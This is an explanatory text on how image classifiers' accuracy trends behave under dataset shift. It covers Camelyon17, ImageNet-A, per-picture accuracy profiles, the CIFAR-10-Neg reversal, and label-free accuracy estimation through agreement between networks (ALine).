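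Later results suggest that the models matter too. In 2025, Baek and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of one CLIP network and tested them on the same family of corruptions. For Gaussian noise, the accuracy trend had an $R^2$ of 0.93 without any change to the covariance of the noise. These classifiers all receive the same features, so noise that damages the features affects every classifier. Separately trained networks can differ in how much they rely on fine detail, which noise can easily hide. The comparison isn't exact because the two experiments also differ in their training data and possibly in the strength of the noise.

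### Tissue samples from a new hospital

Camelyon17 consists of images of small patches of lymph node tissue, and the task is to identify whether a patch contains a tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training images, and the hospitals differ in how they stain and scan their samples. Among models with an original accuracy of 95%, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

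These figures alone show that closeness fails. If two models both have an original accuracy of 95%, the first can be right where the second is wrong on at most 5% of the pictures. If the first then scores 95% at the new hospital and the second scores 50%, the first is right where the second is wrong on at least 45% of the new pictures. That is at least nine times the original share, whereas under the ImageNet parameters it could rise to only 8.5%.

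The dominance probability doesn't warn us about this, because it can't exceed 5% for any two models this accurate.

Miller and colleagues then changed the training to find the cause of the scatter. Averaging each design's accuracy over ten training runs left $R^2$ at 0.39, so random variation between runs doesn't explain it. Starting from ImageNet-trained networks lowered $R^2$ to 0.05. Randomly changing the colours of the training pictures, to imitate differences in staining, raised $R^2$ to 0.77, or 0.95 with accuracy averaged over ten runs. But all the models trained this way had high accuracy on the original test set, so the trend might not extend to weaker ones.

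The test sets were the same throughout these experiments, so the failure can't be due to the shift alone. A plausible explanation is that the models differ in how much they rely on colour. These differences hardly affect accuracy at the original hospitals but affect it a great deal at a hospital that stains its samples differently. Training on altered colours would make the models more alike in their reliance on colour.

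Another possible cause is the small number of tissue slides. The dataset has only 50, and the shifted test set uses ten. Patches from the same slide look alike, so thousands of them may provide much less independent evidence than the same number of patches from separate slides would.

If a slice makes up 5% of a distribution, its measured weight in a sample of 10,000 independent pictures typically differs from its true weight by about 4% of that true weight. The typical difference rises to 31% with 200 pictures and about 140% with ten. In small samples, chance alone can therefore make slices grow and shrink by very different proportions, which scatters even perfectly ordered models around the line.

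Miller and colleagues simulated the problem with CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and cats. They took a few pictures from each class and made altered copies until each test set had 10,000 pictures. The fit was poor with very few source pictures, with an $R^2$ of 0.66, but $R^2$ reached 0.94 with 100 or more per class. Repetition in the training set mattered less, as $R^2$ was still 0.89 with only two source pictures per class for training.

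### ImageNet-A and bent trends

ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong, chosen from labelled pictures downloaded from several online sources. Selecting pictures by a model's mistakes can bend the trend sharply even if the models are ordered.

Suppose we take a set of pictures on which the ResNet-50 has accuracy $\alpha_R$ and remove everything it gets right. In an ordered testbed, every weaker model then scores zero. A stronger model with original accuracy $\alpha$ scores

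$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha-\alpha_R}{1-\alpha_R}.$$

The trend is flat up to $\alpha_R$ and then rises steeply, with a slope of 4.3 for a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy. The slope changes even though the models' mistakes are as similar as they can be, because the selection has removed the slices below the ResNet-50 and enlarged those above it.

Real models aren't ordered, but we can estimate a more realistic trend from measurements by Yan and colleagues and by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues. The table shows what four models would score on the ImageNet validation pictures that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. It uses the versions of BiT and CLIP that were trained on ImageNet labels.

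| Model | Accuracy on all pictures | Estimated accuracy on the ResNet-50's mistakes | If ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70% | 19% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, trained again | 76.5% | 18% | 0% |
| BiT | 82.9% | 47% | 27% |
| CLIP, large | 85.0% | 53% | 36% |

The estimated trend has a similar bend, but its flat part is near 18% instead of zero. The ResNet-50 that selected the pictures scores zero, which puts it 18 points below another network with the same design and the same accuracy on the original test set. A model can therefore fall far off the trend just because someone used it to build the test set.

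ImageNet-A combines this kind of selection with a change of source, so its accuracies will differ from these estimates. Miller and colleagues followed Taori and colleagues in fitting separate lines below and above the ResNet-50's accuracy, but the fit still didn't predict the accuracies of very weak models well.

### One picture at a time

Test-set accuracy is an average over pictures, so it can rise steadily even if accuracy on some pictures falls. Kaplun and colleagues therefore estimated an *accuracy profile* for each picture $x$. The profile, $A_x(p)$, is the chance that a model with overall accuracy $p$ classifies $x$ correctly.

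For CIFAR-10, they trained each network design 50 times and tested the models repeatedly during training. Each point on a picture's profile is the share of runs that classified it correctly when the models had reached a given overall accuracy, such as 60%. They smoothed these points into a curve. For ImageNet, they used ten runs of each of three designs.

The profiles show how the accuracy trend arises. Averaged over the original distribution, they have to equal the overall accuracy, and averaged over the shifted distribution, they give the shifted accuracy:

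$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x\sim P} A_x(p) = p, \qquad \operatorname*{mean}_{x\sim Q} A_x(p) = \alpha'(p).$$

A dataset shift changes the mixture of profiles. The trend is straight if the profiles in the new mixture average to a line, whatever their individual shapes.

Kaplun and colleagues sorted the profiles into four types. *Easy* pictures have a profile near 1 throughout, and *hard* pictures have one near 0. For *compatible* pictures, the chance of success rises in step with overall accuracy. For *non-monotone* pictures, it falls over some range as the models improve. To identify this last type, they added up all the falls in a profile:

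$$\int_0^1 \max\{0,\,-A_x'(p)\}\,dp.$$

If a profile rises to 0.7, falls to 0.5 and then rises to 0.9, its falls total 0.2. Any picture whose falls total more than 0.1 counted as non-monotone. Kaplun and colleagues report that such pictures make up a significant fraction of standard datasets.

One example is a picture of a Dalmatian with a football, labelled "Dalmatian". Weaker networks detect only the dog, while stronger ones also detect the ball and sometimes predict it instead. Ambiguous or wrong labels explain some of these pictures, but not all.

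Non-monotone pictures contradict Recht and colleagues' skill-and-difficulty model, in which greater skill raises the chance of success on every picture. They also violate nesting, as do some other pictures, because in an exactly ordered testbed every profile would be a single step from 0 to 1.

Some types of picture contribute more to dominance than others. If two independently trained models have overall accuracies of 60% and 80%, the chance that the weaker one is right and the stronger one wrong on picture $x$ is $A_x(0.6)\,(1-A_x(0.8))$. This is close to zero for easy and hard pictures, 0.12 for compatible ones, and 0.36 for a non-monotone picture whose profile falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

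Compatible pictures break nesting but preserve the trend. The stronger model is still more likely to get each of them right, so a test set of only compatible pictures would give an exact line. The weaker model does systematically better on non-monotone pictures, so a shift towards them can reverse the ranking.

### CIFAR-10-Neg

Kaplun and colleagues built CIFAR-10-Neg to produce such a reversal. To filter out bad labels, they removed every picture from the CINIC-10 test set that a fine-tuned CLIP model got wrong. They then used several ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 to choose the 100 most non-monotone pictures in each of the ten classes. As the accuracy of standard models on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, their accuracy on these 1,000 pictures falls by nearly 20 points.

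For models trained on CIFAR-10, the trend on CINIC-10 as a whole has an $R^2$ of 0.991, so the same source of pictures can produce both an almost perfect line and a reversed trend.

The reversal on CIFAR-10-Neg requires the weaker model to be right and the stronger one wrong on at least 20% of the pictures. If that share is 5% on CIFAR-10, even the loose closeness parameters that Mania and Sra needed for CIFAR-10.1 would let it rise only to 17.5%. Closeness therefore fails, and the models aren't ordered on the new pictures.

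Some of the result follows from the selection, since the pictures are ones on which ResNet-18s get worse. DenseNet-121 was not used in the selection but shows the same reversal, which is stronger evidence. The two designs therefore tend to get worse on the same pictures, so similarity between models can help reverse the trend as well as produce it.

Pretrained models don't show the reversal. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet, as well as CLIP, become more accurate on CIFAR-10-Neg as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rises. CLIP's result is partly due to how the test set was made. It contains only images that a fully fine-tuned CLIP model classifies correctly, so that model scores 100% by design. This filtering may also raise the accuracy of other pretrained networks, if they tend to classify the same images correctly as CLIP.

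Pretraining also made non-monotone pictures much rarer on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, which was not filtered in this way. On that test set, the profiles of a ResNet-18 without pretraining were closer to those of a DenseNet-121 without pretraining than to those of a pretrained ResNet-18. Whether better models do worse on a picture therefore depends on how the models were trained as well as on the picture, and much less on their architecture.

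CIFAR-10-Neg shows that a reversal is possible with real, correctly labelled photographs, but Kaplun and colleagues searched for the most extreme pictures, so it doesn't show that a reversal is likely. When they looked only at the dogs in ImageNetV2, by contrast, they still found a strong trend with overall ImageNet accuracy.

### Agreement between networks

Measuring all of these trends requires labels for the shifted pictures. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a related pattern that requires no labels. They measured the *agreement* between two networks, the share of pictures on which both give the same answer. This differs from model similarity because if one network calls a dog a cat and the other calls it a horse, both are wrong but they don't agree.

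The researchers used at least 150 models for most shifts and 50 for ImageNetV2. For each pair of networks, they plotted agreement on the shifted images against agreement on the original ones, using the probit scale. When the accuracies fell close to a line, the agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The agreement trend was weak when the accuracy trend was weak.

This doesn't follow from the accuracy trend alone. Older methods such as random forests and nearest neighbours follow the same accuracy line as neural networks on foggy CIFAR-10 images, but agreement between them follows a different line. The agreement between two networks also generally differs from the accuracy of either one, so the two plots don't show the same numbers.

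### Estimating accuracy without labels

If the two lines match, we can find the accuracy line without labelling any shifted pictures. The simpler of two methods, ALine-S, fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$ to the agreements of all pairs. It then applies them to a model's original accuracy:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_Q = \Phi\!\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+b\right).$$

For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of $a=0.972$ and an intercept of $b=-0.274$. Based on this line, a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should score 70.7% on ImageNetV2. The actual accuracy line, with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, gives 68.7%, so the estimate is two points too high.

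ALine-S gives the same estimate to every model with the same original accuracy. ALine-D also uses the agreement of particular pairs. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the probit accuracies of two models on the original pictures, $u_A$ and $u_B$ their unknown probit accuracies on the shifted ones, and $v$ and $w$ their probit agreement on each. If both lines have slope $a$ and the same intercept, the intercept cancels out, leaving

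$$\frac{u_A+u_B}{2} = w + a\left(\frac{z_A+z_B}{2}-v\right).$$

Each pair of models gives one such equation. Fifty models give 1,225 equations for 50 unknown accuracies, and ALine-D finds the values that fit them best. It needs at least three models.

The table shows the results that Baek and colleagues reported in 2022. The last column is the average error of ALine-D in percentage points.

| Shifted test set | Accuracy slope | Agreement slope | Accuracy $R^2$ | Agreement $R^2$ | Error |
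|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 |
| FMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 |

A linear agreement trend doesn't guarantee a good accuracy estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, the linear fits for agreement and accuracy are both almost perfect, but their slopes differ by more than chance would explain, and the estimation error is the largest among the shifts with strong trends. Without labels, we can check that the agreements lie on a line but not that the accuracies lie on the same line.

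On most shifts, ALine-D estimated accuracy better than older methods, which use a model's confidence or raw agreement. The best of these was more accurate than ALine-D on ImageNetV2, with an error of 1.1 points, but was off by 11.9 points on Camelyon17. On iWildCam, averaging the models' confidence gave a slightly smaller error than ALine-D.

Someone with only one model can use copies saved during its training instead of a testbed. With these copies, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

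No method of this kind can work for every shift. If someone gave the shifted pictures different labels, the networks would still give the same answers and agree just as often, but their accuracies would change. Baek and colleagues also set aside the curved and negative trends that others had reported, so their results don't show how well ALine would work on a test set like CIFAR-10-Neg.

### Can nested errors explain the agreement line?

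For ordered models, we can work out what the agreement line should be. Let B be the stronger of two ordered models, and let $s$ be the share of their common mistakes on which they choose the same wrong label. They agree when A is right, because B is then right too, and when both make the same mistake:

$$\text{agreement} = \alpha_A + s\,(1-\alpha_B).$$

If two models never choose the same wrong label, $s$ is zero and their agreement equals the weaker model's accuracy. This holds on both test sets if the models are ordered on both, so the agreement line matches the accuracy line exactly. Nested errors could therefore explain the 2022 result when there are many classes and the wrong answers are spread across them.

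But the match gets worse as models give the same wrong answer more often. Suppose two ordered models have original accuracies of 70% and 80% and follow the ImageNetV2 formula, which gives shifted accuracies of 57.5% and 68.6%. If they give the same wrong label to half of the images they both misclassify, their agreement falls from 80% on the original test set to 73.2% on the shifted one. On the accuracy line, an original value of 80% corresponds to a shifted value of 68.6%, so the agreement is 4.6 points above the line.

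With two classes, two models that are both wrong on an image must give the same answer, so $s$ is 1. The agreement in this example would then fall from 90% to 88.9%, about nine points above the accuracy line. Ordered models in a two-class problem can have matching lines only in special cases, such as when accuracy does not drop, so matching lines usually require models that make partly different mistakes.

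Baek and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for linear classifiers with two classes. They measure the similarity of two classifiers by the angle between their directions, adjusted for the spread of the data. Even when a shift only rescales the data, so that the accuracy line is exact, the agreement line matches it only if each pair's similarity falls within a certain range. Larger shifts narrow this range and move it towards zero, so the classifiers have to be less alike.

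They also found that agreement can wrongly suggest that accuracies don't follow a line. For the classifiers built on CLIP features, accuracy and agreement both showed strong trends on 13 of 19 corruptions. On the other six, the accuracies still followed a line but the agreements were more scattered. With Gaussian noise, for example, $R^2$ was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement. On these six, more of the variation in the CLIP features lay in a few directions, which in their theory makes the similarity of pairs vary more.

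The opposite error would be more dangerous, because someone could see a straight agreement line and trust an accuracy trend that doesn't exist. For their family of linear classifiers, Baek and colleagues proved that one part of the agreement residual has a lower bound that grows with the largest accuracy residual. They take this as a guarantee against such errors, but the proof covers only normally distributed data with two classes.
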